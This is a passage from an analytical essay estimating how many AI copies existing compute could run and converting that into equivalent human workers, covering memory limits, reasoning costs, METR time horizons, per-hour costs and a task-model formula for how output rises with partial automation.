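Karnofsky's training run uses about 33,000 times as much compute as the one in the example, but his model takes only 15 times as much compute to run. These two ratios account for the whole difference between the two copy counts, a factor of about 2,200. At 10 tokens per second, his inputs imply a model with 5 trillion parameters and about 33 quadrillion tokens of training data.

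Karnofsky took the figures from Cotra's forecast. He assumed a training run ten times larger than her central estimate of what would be affordable in 2036. He also assumed that running the model would take a tenth as much compute as her central estimate for the human brain. The several hundred million copies therefore apply only to that hypothetical future model. xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, reportedly took about 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, split about evenly between the initial stage and later training. Karnofsky's run would be about 5,000 times larger.

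The more doubtful assumption is that a model trained with so much computation would need so little to run. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the computation for a single use of a model is usually close to the square root of the computation for training it, though this varies a lot. If that pattern held, a training run 33,000 times larger would produce a model that needs about 180 times as much computation to run. Karnofsky's training budget would then be enough to run about 26 million copies for a year. If each copy instead needed 10^16 FLOP per second, as Cotra guessed for a transformative model, the same budget would run only about 3 million.

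None of this refutes Karnofsky's argument. He called the figure a starting point, because the first copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run copies more efficiently. He thought this could quickly lead to billions of copies. But anyone who quotes "several hundred million" as the size of the first wave is also assuming a 10^30 FLOP training run and a small model.

### Memory and the speed of each copy

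The formula counts arithmetic, but a chip running a language model often spends most of its time reading from memory. The model writes one token at a time, and the chip must read the parameters again for each one. According to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), writing tokens this way takes only about two arithmetic operations per byte of parameters read. Most of the arithmetic units in a data-centre chip are therefore idle. Reading a prompt uses the chip much more efficiently because the model can process all the tokens at once, and training has the same advantage.

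Batching solves much of the problem. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to write the next token for many copies. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip working with short texts:

time per token = the larger of *pN*/*B* and 2*Nb*/*C*

Here *p* is the number of bytes per parameter, *B* is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, *b* is the number of copies in the batch, and *C* is the chip's FLOP per second. The first term is the time for reading and the second is the time for arithmetic. They are equal when *b* = *pC*/(2*B*), which is the best batch size. A smaller batch leaves some of the chip's arithmetic capacity unused, and a larger one slows every copy down without producing more tokens per second in total.

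A hypothetical chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second and reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second. With two bytes per parameter, the best batch is about 300 copies. If the model has 8 billion parameters, one copy running alone writes about 200 tokens per second and uses about 0.3% of the chip's arithmetic capacity. The chip could run 300 copies, each at the same speed, for almost the same cost. Memory bandwidth therefore needn't reduce the count much, as long as there is enough work to fill the batches.

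The hardware can run fewer copies when they work on long texts. A model stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess everything it has read for each new token. The copies in a batch share the parameters, but each copy working on its own text needs its own cache, which grows with every token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the cache can be as large as the model itself.

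Suppose a server has 640 gigabytes of memory, the model takes up 140, and each token of text adds a third of a megabyte to the cache. The remaining 500 gigabytes can fit about 1,500 copies that each hold 1,000 tokens in context, but only 15 that each hold 100,000. An office assistant that must remember a long project would be much closer to the 100,000-token case. Engineers can compress the cache, but a count based on short chats will be far too high for copies that need long contexts.

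Erdil mainly studies the trade-off between cost and speed. A developer can make each copy faster by splitting the model across more chips, so that each chip has less data to read. But the chips must exchange results several times in every layer of the model, and in his model of this process the delays grow roughly with the square root of the number of chips. Beyond a certain point, adding chips makes the copy slower. In a simplified version that ignores limits on how much data the connections between chips can carry, tokens at the highest possible speed cost about three times as much as the cheapest ones. A developer who ran every copy at that speed would therefore get about a third as much total output from the same hardware as at the cheapest speed.

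Even the simplified model matched commercial speeds fairly well. In 2024, the fastest services on ordinary Nvidia chips ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at about 400 tokens per second and the 70-billion-parameter version at about 150. Both speeds were within about a factor of two of the maximum Erdil calculated.

If chip utilisation, the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice, is the same in training and in running copies, it cancels out of the formula as *N* does. If chips reached 40% of their top speed in training but only 10% when running copies, the number of copies would fall from 450,000 to about 112,000.

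Better hardware could raise the number again. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) says that today's chips, with their very fast arithmetic, are poorly matched to generating text, and recommends work on memory and on faster communication between chips. Some companies already sell chips designed for generating text. Groq's design keeps all working data in on-chip memory and spreads the model across many chips, according to *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026). If copies mostly run on hardware like this, the arithmetic speed of the training cluster will be a poor guide to their number, and the supply of memory may matter more. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* notes that the fastest memory is already scarce.

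### Which chips would run the copies

A developer probably wouldn't switch its whole training cluster to running copies, because it would also want to train the next model and test new ideas, especially if the last model had just proved extremely valuable. Keeping half the cluster for research would halve the number of copies it could run.

But developers also have chips outside the training cluster, which they use to run models for customers. Erdil notes that running models now costs about as much in total as training them, and sometimes more. A company with a busy product may therefore have enough of these other chips to make up for the training chips it keeps back.

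Other companies' chips could matter much more than the developer's own. A commenter on *Counting AGIs*, a post on how many AGIs there might be at first, objected to counting only the developer's hardware. The commenter argued that companies would bid for computing power and that the chips would end up running AGIs whoever won. A government or company that feared theft might refuse to run its model on anyone else's servers, but the commenter expected that to last only a few months.

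In *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*, Finnveden estimated that the world's AI chips could perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP per second in 2023. At half their top speed, they could have run about 300 million copies of the 333-billion-parameter model from the worked example, each writing 10 tokens per second. That is close to Karnofsky's figure, but it involves an ordinary model and no enormous training run. Finnveden warned that many of the chips didn't have enough memory to run large models efficiently, and he thought even a quarter of the total was probably too much to count on. A quarter would be 75 million copies, over 160 times as many as the training cluster could run.

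The training cluster gives a reasonable estimate of how many copies can run in the first weeks, when the developer is still limited to the hardware it has. For later years, a better starting point is the world's stock of suitable chips and the share of it that buyers want to devote to this kind of work.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Using more computation per answer, known as inference scaling, lets a developer improve results without training a larger model, but the hardware can then handle fewer tasks.

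Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) pointed out that if the model needs 100 times as much computation per task to reach a given level of ability, the number of copies the developer can run at first falls by a factor of 100, so it can do only 1% as many tasks as an equally capable model that doesn't need the extra reasoning.

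In the worked example, this leaves 4,500 copies. Ord notes in a footnote that the same loss could be described as keeping all 450,000 copies but having each take 100 times as long to finish a task. Amodei had put AI systems at 10 to 100 times human speed, so a hundredfold slowdown would leave them at human speed or as little as a tenth of it.

If a human-level system is expensive to run, its owner also misses out on large profits that could buy chips for more copies. Ord argues that heavy reasoning could make the first such systems more expensive than the people they might replace. Researchers could study them and politicians could see demonstrations, but few businesses would have a reason to use them.

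Developers may accept the extra computation that reasoning requires because it can replace a lot of training. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that, for most language tasks, developers could cut training computation by about a factor of 10 by using 10 to 100 times as much computation per answer. For tasks where a computer can check many attempts with little computation, such as formal proofs and some programming, they thought that using 100,000 to a million times as much computation per answer could cut training computation by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

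This makes the first wave smaller still. A developer that takes the saving on ordinary language tasks needs a training cluster only a tenth as large, but each answer uses 10 to 100 times as much compute. The cluster can then handle between a hundredth and a thousandth as many tasks as the larger one could. But the system might arrive years earlier, because it doesn't have to wait for the larger training run. Ord compares two systems of equal ability, but the other system may not exist yet when the reasoning system is ready.

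Reasoning also makes the memory problem worse, because every intermediate step adds tokens to the cache. A model that writes 100 times as much may therefore need more than 100 times the hardware. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* notes that reasoning models shift more of the work into the stage limited by memory bandwidth.

A hundredfold increase in computation on every task is probably too pessimistic. Ord notes that a system can use 1,000 times as much computation on a hard mathematical problem as on a simple one. If 1 task in 100 needs 1,000 times the usual computation and the rest need no extra, the average rises by a factor of only about 11. The extra computation is the biggest problem if the hard tasks are the most important ones, as they may well be in research.

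The most common reply to Ord is that the price of a given level of ability falls quickly. Little more than a year after GPT-4's release, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the price. Companies can cut prices by accepting lower profits, but they don't always have much profit to give up. Erdil found that companies running Llama 3 in 2024 seemed to charge less than twice what it cost to rent the chips.

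Ord had made his argument earlier in 2025 in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, written for the research group Forethought. That version cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms and hardware had been cutting the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 about fourfold a year. If the cost of running a model of fixed ability fell at the same rate, offsetting a hundredfold increase would take a little over three years, or two years if the cost fell tenfold a year.

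Part of the fall can come from training a model to do without long reasoning, as happened with AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It chose moves by running its neural network thousands of times to search through possible continuations. The developers then trained the network to predict the result of that search, and repeated the process. By the end, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search, far above the best human players. It was still rated 3,055 when it ran the network only once per move, without search. That is about the level of a human professional, and reaching it had once taken a long search.

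Language models may not improve as smoothly, because few tasks have a result as clear as a win at Go. Ord thought the process might stop early or need ever larger models. Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates suggest that at least some of the saving is available. They thought developers could cut the computation per answer tenfold or more by increasing training computation 10- to 100-fold.

Ord is probably right about the first wave, and his critics about what follows. If one fixed level of ability is enough to transform the economy, falling costs will make copies plentiful within a few years of its arrival. But if the work always needs the most capable system, developers may spend each saving on even longer reasoning, and the best system could remain scarce for as long as they do. A three-year delay, though minor in economic history, would matter a great deal to a government trying to prepare.

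### Common mistakes

One copy can serve many chat users, so counting each chat as a copy is an easy mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot 15 questions a day and gets 500 tokens in reply to each uses 7,500 tokens. A copy writing 10 tokens per second all day produces 864,000 tokens, so it could serve about 115 such people. A service with 100 million of these users would need about 870,000 copies, plus some spare capacity for busy hours.

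Estimates based on a chip's advertised top speed can be even more misleading, because they assume full batches, short texts and perfect engineering. At that speed, the chip in the batching example would produce about 62,500 tokens per second with an 8-billion-parameter model, but it would produce about 200 if it ran only one copy.

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. For these models, *N* cancels out of the formula only if it means the number of active parameters in both training and running. Using active parameters for the training figure and total parameters for the running figure gives far too few copies. The total still matters for memory, because the hardware must store all the parameters even when most are idle.

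Forecasters can also easily double-count the extra computation that reasoning requires. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens per task, a forecaster can assume either 1% as many copies working at the old pace or the same number of copies working at 1% of that pace. Making both changes reduces the estimated work by a factor of 10,000 instead of 100.

Finally, "copies for a year" measures an amount of work, not the number of copies running at once. Karnofsky's 10^16 seconds is enough to run about 317 million copies for a year, or a billion copies for almost four months. If training had taken four months, the same chips could run a billion copies at once.

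## Converting copies into human workers

The hardware and the model determine how many tokens a developer can produce in a day. To compare that output with a workforce, a forecaster needs to know how many tokens it takes to do a person's daily work. The forecaster can't count one copy as one worker, because copies and people differ in too many ways.

Speed is the easiest factor to account for. A copy writing 10 tokens per second produces about 450 words a minute, which is not much faster than human thought. Working hours make a bigger difference. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, while a copy can work all of them, so one copy could fill about four jobs if it matched a person in every other way.

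A model may also need more work than a person to get the same result. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, an article on a personal website, cites results from OSWorld, a test of using ordinary desktop software. The best AI agent completed 72.7% of the tasks and people 72.4%, but agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps. Other tasks take a model less work. For example, it can translate a page with far fewer tokens than it would take to write out a human translator's thoughts.

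Someone may also have to check the result. If a copy writes a report in five minutes and a manager spends two hours looking for mistakes in it, those two hours are part of the work needed to produce the report.

Forecasters therefore count digital workers instead of copies. A digital worker is the amount of AI needed to do as much work as one full-time human on the tasks the AI can do. Because the definition covers only those tasks, a large number of digital workers can't necessarily do every job. For example, a million digital workers that can only write software couldn't staff a hospital ward.

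### Epoch AI's seven million

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated the number for a single company. Their post for Epoch AI begins with the tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 model could produce in a day:

1. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and used 44% of it to run models. That is about 480,000 H100-equivalents.
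2. At top speed, 480,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. Epoch AI assumed that chips running models reach only 5–30% of their top speed, and settled on about 10^25.
3. GPT-5 probably has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could then produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
4. Usage figures gave a second estimate. ChatGPT probably sent 4 billion messages a day, and at 4,000 tokens each that makes 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, brings the total to 20 trillion.

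A mixture of the two estimates had a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The API share may be too low, because OpenAI (2025) announced that month that its API was handling 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.6 trillion a day, about twice what Epoch AI had assumed. Correcting this would raise the usage estimate to about 25 trillion, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

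The second conversion uses tasks, mostly in software, that METR had timed skilled people doing. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks therefore takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and 19 trillion tokens a day would be enough to do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

This conversion is better because it measures finished work. There is no reason to expect a model to get as much done with 240,000 tokens as a person does in a day, even though the person may think that many tokens' worth of words. Its weakness is that METR's tasks come from a narrow range of jobs, and Epoch AI didn't want to rely on them too heavily.

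Combining the two conversions gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the METR range, so the thinking-speed conversion seems mainly to have raised the interval's upper end. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.

### Dividing by a human brain

An older method uses computing power instead of tokens, dividing the amount available by an estimate of what a human brain performs, usually 10^15 FLOP per second. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 per second, enough to match roughly 100,000 brains.

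Epoch AI states that 100,000 is around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times larger. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million. The abstract in a catalogue entry for the post by Denain and colleagues also mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, and the post describes the world's working population as two orders of magnitude larger than its estimate, which fits 50 million better than 7 million. Epoch AI most likely lowered the median in a late revision without updating all of the text, though it doesn't say so.

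Even a ratio of 70 overstates the gap, because the brain method counts brains running day and night, whereas the token method counts people who work eight hours a day. The same chips could cover three eight-hour shifts, so the brain method gives the equivalent of about 350,000 workers. The token method's 7 million is 20 times that.

The remaining gap comes from assuming that human-level work requires as much computation as the brain performs. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, a brain performing 10^15 FLOP per second uses about 120 trillion FLOP per token of thought. GPT-5 uses at most 600 billion FLOP per token. It may need many more tokens than a person to finish a task, but usually not 200 times as many.

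The brain method also depends on which estimate of the brain a forecaster uses. At the low end of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's range, OpenAI's chips would have amounted to one person. The method was reasonable when no AI could do an hour of professional work, because there was nothing else to measure. Forecasters still use versions of it in long-range models. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how automation might affect the economy, calculates its number of digital workers from the computing power used to run AI, though it can vary how much computation different tasks require.

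### The estimate a year later

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the computing power of 1.743 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.251 to 2.185 million. OpenAI used about half of it to run models. Epoch AI derived the estimate from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, using Nvidia's sales to convert power into chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending on cloud computing implies a similar number, 1.64 million. The total probably omits chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which might add as much as 25%.

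OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projected roughly the same growth rate for 2026. Nine months at that rate would have brought the total to about 4.9 million H100-equivalents by the end of September.

The number of tokens a model needs for a day's work is harder to update. *OpenAI supera la soglia del miliardo di utenti attivi* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, reports OpenAI's claim that it trained GPT-5.6 to take more direct routes and finish tasks with fewer tokens. But people now give agents longer and more complicated jobs, which require more tokens. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests watching whether future systems can stay between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens per human workday.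 Taking that range as 2 to 20 million gives the new estimate below. The right-hand column is a new calculation that Epoch AI has not endorsed.

| Input | October 2025 | End of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 4.9 million |
| Share running models | 44% | 50% |
| H100-equivalents running models | 480,000 | 2.5 million |
| Tokens per H100-equivalent per day | 40 million | 40 million (assumed unchanged) |
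| Tokens per day | 19 trillion | 98 trillion |
| Tokens per human workday | 0.8–8 million | 2–20 million |
| Digital workers | 2.4–24 million | 5–50 million |
| Middle of the range | about 7 million | about 15 million |

OpenAI could run five times as many tokens as a year earlier, but the estimate of equivalent human workers only doubles because Epoch AI now assumes that each workday takes more tokens. With Epoch AI's old range for tokens per workday, the middle of the estimate would be close to 40 million workers.

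The assumption that each H100-equivalent still produces 40 million tokens a day could be too low or too high. *AGI* also reports that OpenAI speeds up its models with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all at once. That raises output per chip. But as Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains, an H100-equivalent measures peak arithmetic speed, so newer chips will produce fewer than 40 million tokens per H100-equivalent if their memory hasn't kept pace.

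Usage data provide a partial check on the table's figure of 98 trillion tokens a day. Panto, a software vendor whose figures may be unreliable, reports that OpenAI's API was handling 15 billion tokens a minute in 2026. If ChatGPT's use grew in the same proportion, OpenAI was producing about 60 trillion tokens a day, which is the same order of magnitude.

Google's volume is larger still. *Google pokazał swoją potęgę* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that Google's products together were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. The May figure is about 100 trillion tokens a day. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's API alone was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October, up from 7 billion a year before. Much of Google's total consists of summaries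 above search results, which people read for a few seconds and which rarely replace anyone's work.

Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide at the end of 2025, and that the stock was tripling each year. At that rate, it would have reached about 36 million by the end of September 2026. If half of these chips ran language models as productively as OpenAI's did, they would produce about 720 trillion tokens a day, enough for 36 to 360 million digital workers, with a middle value of about 115 million. Half is a generous assumption, because companies use many of the chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos.

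### Which tokens to count

Companies usually report the tokens their models process, which can include everything a model reads as well as what it writes. Agents read far more than they write, because they send their instructions, notes and earlier results back through the model at every step.

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed quotes METR's figures for agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In an eight-hour run, an agent used about 29 million input tokens and wrote about 500,000. If one run counts as one worker's day, the 46 trillion tokens that Google's API handles daily equal 92 million workers when divided by what the agent wrote, or 1.6 million when divided by everything it processed. If Google's figure includes input, the smaller answer is much nearer the truth. Neither total precisely measures the load on the chips, because rereading takes little compute when the hardware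 can reuse cached results.

Milkweed avoided the problem by converting costs into chip time. In METR's studies, AI did roughly 13 hours of human work for about $80, or $6 an hour. That was half the hourly price of an H100 on Amazon's cloud, so half an hour of H100 time should replace an hour of expert labour. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Milkweed counted at the end of 2024 could therefore do 8 million hours of work every hour.

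Epoch AI's estimate implies about 12 minutes of H100 time per human hour, which is reasonably close to Milkweed's 30 minutes. But Amazon's price was unusually high. According to Epoch AI's documentation, one-year H100 rentals were in the low $2s per hour through 2024. At $2, the same $6 would rent three hours, and the chips could then supply only 1.3 million hours of work every hour. Since people work about a third of the day, this equals about 4 million eight-hour workers. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because part of the $6 was the AI company's profit.

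The article with the OSWorld results estimates 6.8 million digital employees worldwide in early 2026. This total is close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by coincidence. Epoch AI's figure is for a single company, and the article starts from about 6 million chips, far fewer than Epoch AI's 16 million. The article also gives each employee a stream of 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week and leaves the stream idle for the other 128.

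### Allowing for failure

All these estimates assume that the AI completes the task. METR measures how often models succeed by giving them tasks that it has timed people doing. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 214 minutes. By May 2026, METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction to its method in March had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 16-hour figure is therefore a rough lower bound for one model, too uncertain to extrapolate from with much confidence.

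METR finds these horizons by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. In its first study of this kind, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. When the two differ by a factor of four, METR's type of curve reduces to a simple formula:

chance of success = *H*/(*H* + *t*)

*H* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of the task. The formula gives these approximate success rates:

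| 50% horizon | One-hour task | Eight-hour task | Forty-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 214 minutes | 78% | 31% | 8% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 67% | 29% |

Newer models may have flatter curves, which would make them a little worse than this at short tasks and a little better at long ones.

Giving the AI eight one-hour tasks instead of a single eight-hour one doesn't help much by itself. If each task has a 94% chance of success and the day's work needs all eight, the chance of completing the day's work is 61%. Checking the work after each hour would catch mistakes before they spread, but it would take up somebody's time.

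To account for the time a person spends checking the AI's work and doing the tasks it fails, suppose that checking a task takes a fraction *c* of the time needed to do it, and that the AI succeeds with probability *p*. On a task of *h* hours, the person saves *h* − *ch* − (1 − *p*)*h* = (*p* − *c*)*h* hours, so each digital worker replaces *p* − *c* of a human worker.

If checking a task takes a fifth as long as doing it, a model with a 16-hour horizon replaces 0.47 of a person on day-long tasks. A model with GPT-5's horizon replaces 0.11 of a person, so Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would have saved the labour of fewer than 800,000 people. If checking takes a larger fraction of the time needed to do the task than the AI's chance of success, the person would save time by working alone.

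The formula assumes that the checker notices every mistake, which is optimistic. But the formula is too pessimistic when a computer can do the checking, because the AI can then try again without taking up anyone's time. Retrying has limits, though, since a model that fails once at a problem often fails again for the same reason.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. People do give agents long tasks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that by May 2026, 70.2% of individual users of Codex, its programming agent, had made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour. But the agents didn't necessarily complete those requests.

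### What an hour of AI work costs

By most estimates, AI is far cheaper than people on the tasks it can do. The AI costs in the table are for work that would take a person an hour, except for those given per hour of running time.

| Source | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-5 debugging software | $1–10 | $50–100 |
| METR's RE-Bench runs, as Milkweed quotes them | about $15 per hour of running | about $230 |
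| McNamara and Marpu, digital labour in general | $0.10–0.50 per hour of running | $14–55 |

*Exponential Shift* (McNamara and Marpu, 2025) gives the lowest figures, which are hard to reconcile with the others. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, 50 cents buys 50,000 tokens. GPT-5 typically needed at least twice that for an hour-long METR task.

Companies that use agents heavily may pay more than any of these figures. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that the median OpenAI researcher spends about $600 a day on AI. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, adds that in mid-August 2026 the research staff logged 3.14 "agent-workdays" for every eight-hour human shift. That comes to about $190 per agent-workday, or $24 an hour. This is only a rough guide because it combines the median researcher's spending with what appears to be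 an average for the whole staff. An agent-workday also seems to measure how long agents ran, so it could represent more or less than a day of human work.

Even at $24 an hour, an AI costs much less than a software engineer, but supervising it can cost more than running it. If an engineer earns $75 an hour and checking takes a fifth as long as the work, checking each hour of AI work costs $15, which is more than Epoch AI's figure of $1–10 for running the model. In that case, the employer would save more by making the output easier to check than by making the model cheaper.

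The total bill can be high even when the hourly cost is low. According to ITPro, Uber encouraged its staff to use as much AI as possible and spent its entire annual AI budget in four months.

### Against the world's workforce

About 3.6 billion people are employed, according to recent International Labour Organization estimates. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers would add 0.2% to that workforce. The updated middle estimate for the whole world, 115 million, would add about 3%. If all 115 million did day-long tasks with a 16-hour horizon and checking took a fifth of the time, they would replace about 54 million people, or 1.5% of the world's workers.

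Most people's jobs involve physical work, so Milkweed compared digital workers only with the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. The 54 million digital workers equal about 5% of that number. Milkweed had expected the chips to be able to cover 1% of knowledge work in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, if the cost of running a model kept falling tenfold a year. The estimate of 115 million digital workers, before any discount for failure, is close to the 2026 forecast, but it is based on a larger stock of chips and assumes no fall in cost per token. To reach 100% in 2027, the number of digital workers would have to grow much faster than the stock of chips, which triples each year.

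These totals are far from precise, and some inputs contribute much more of the uncertainty than others:

| Input | Range | High value divided by low |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Share of top speed the chips reach | 5–30% | 6 |
| Computation per token | 100–600 billion FLOP | 6 |
| Human workers replaced per digital worker, day-long tasks | 0.11–0.47 | 4 |
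| Tokens per human workday | 0.24–190 million | about 800 |

The answer depends most on the number of tokens per human workday. The low end of the range for that number is Epoch AI's figure for human thought. The high end comes from OpenAI's researchers. ITPro reports an average market price of 99 cents per million tokens in September 2026, and at that price $190 per agent-workday would buy about 190 million tokens. The researchers probably use more expensive models, so the true figure may be several times lower. But if a day's work took 190 million tokens, OpenAI's chips could support only about half a million digital workers.

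Even the narrower range of 2 to 20 million leaves the result uncertain by a factor of ten. AI companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many tokens their agents use on finished jobs, counting input and output separately, and how long a person would have taken. The result also depends on how efficient the model is. If a new model needed half as many tokens for the same work, OpenAI's digital workforce would double on the day of release. Doubling it by adding chips takes about six months at the company's recent growth rate.

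## How much output rises when AI can do only some tasks

Digital workers raise output most when they can do whatever work is in short supply. If they can do only some tasks, people still have to do the rest, and additional copies eventually produce only more of what is already plentiful. Economists study this with task models, which treat output as a combination of many tasks that people or machines can do. In these models, the rise in output depends on the number of copies, the share of tasks they can do, and how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another.

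### Cooks, waiters and the elasticity of substitution

A restaurant has five cooks and five waiters, and cooking and serving matter equally. The owner hires five more cooks. If every meal needs a fixed amount of serving, the extra food goes unserved and the restaurant earns nothing more. If customers don't mind fetching their own plates, the new cooks are worth as much as any other five workers.

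The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. In a restaurant, it is zero when every meal needs fixed amounts of cooking and serving, and very large when cooking can fully replace serving. Most work is somewhere in between. For example, a restaurant owner with too many cooks could offer better food or choose dishes that are quick to serve, and customers might put up with slower service.

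More precisely, the elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of two quantities changes when the ratio of their prices changes by 1%. If it is 0.5 and cooking becomes half as expensive relative to serving, the restaurant uses about 41% more cooking relative to serving. Cooking's share of the bill shrinks because its price fell by more than its quantity rose. This happens whenever the elasticity is below 1, which is why a task can become very cheap without coming to make up most of the economy.

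If robots provide unlimited free cooking, the five cooks can become waiters. This doubles the amount of serving, which would by itself double the restaurant's output. The abundance of cooking also makes up for some of the shortage of waiters, and at an elasticity of 0.5 this doubles output again. The restaurant then produces four times as much as before, measured by its value to customers, and adding more kitchen robots would not increase output further.

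### A formula for copies and abilities

The same reasoning applies to a whole economy. The formula below is new and simpler than any of the published models. It assumes that labour is the only input, people can change jobs freely, and digital workers can't help at all with tasks beyond AI.

Let *L* be the human workforce, *N* the number of digital workers and *f* the automated share (the share of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, that AI can do without a human). At an elasticity of 0.5, total output is the harmonic mean of the outputs of all the tasks, which is 1 divided by the average of 1/output. The scarcest tasks affect a harmonic mean the most, so having too few waiters would hold down total output.

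1. With no AI, people spread themselves evenly over the tasks and output is *L*.
2. The first digital workers take over some of the tasks they can do, and people move to the others until every task again has the same amount of labour. Output is *L* + *N*, just as if the newcomers were human.
3. This continues until AI fully staffs its tasks and no people are left on them, which happens at *N* = *fL*/(1 − *f*).
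4. Any further digital workers can only crowd into tasks that already have enough labour. Output is then 1/(*f*²/*N* + (1 − *f*)²/*L*).
5. As *N* grows without limit, the first term in the denominator disappears. Output approaches *L*/(1 − *f*)² but can never pass it.

The table sets *L* to 1, so copies are in multiples of the human workforce and output is in multiples of today's output. The last column shows how long output could keep doubling every 2.5 years, the rate in Cotra's definition of transformative AI, before reaching the ceiling.

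| Automated share | Copies needed for full staffing | Output at full staffing | Output with 10 workforces of copies | Ceiling | Years to ceiling at Cotra's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 1.43 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 3.64 | 4 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 11.0 | 100 | 16.6 |

Once there are enough copies of an AI to staff the tasks it can do, adding more can't make up for its missing abilities. If AI can do half of all tasks, increasing the number of copies from 10 times the world's human workforce to 100 times raises output from 3.64 to 3.96 times today's level. If the number of copies stayed at 10 times the workforce but they could do 60% of tasks, output would rise to 5.10 times today's level.

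Until there are enough copies to do all the work AI is capable of, output depends on the number of copies rather than on how many kinds of task AI can do. The middle estimate of 115 million digital workers for September 2026 is about 3% of the world's workforce, so even if they never failed, they could raise output by only about 3%. This holds for any automated share of tasks above 3%. The shortage of copies may not last long. If the number of digital workers tripled every year along with the stock of chips, it would equal the human workforce in about three years. An AI that could do half of all tasks would then have enough copies to do them, and only new abilities could push output past four times today's level.

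A decade of growth at Cotra's pace multiplies output by 16. The ceiling is above 16 only if AI can do more than 75% of tasks, so below that share no number of copies is enough. An AI that can do only slightly more than 75% needs very many copies. It would take about 118 workforces of copies at 76%, about 28 at 80%, and 15 at 100%. Above 75%, copies and abilities can therefore partly substitute for each other.

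### What the right elasticity might be

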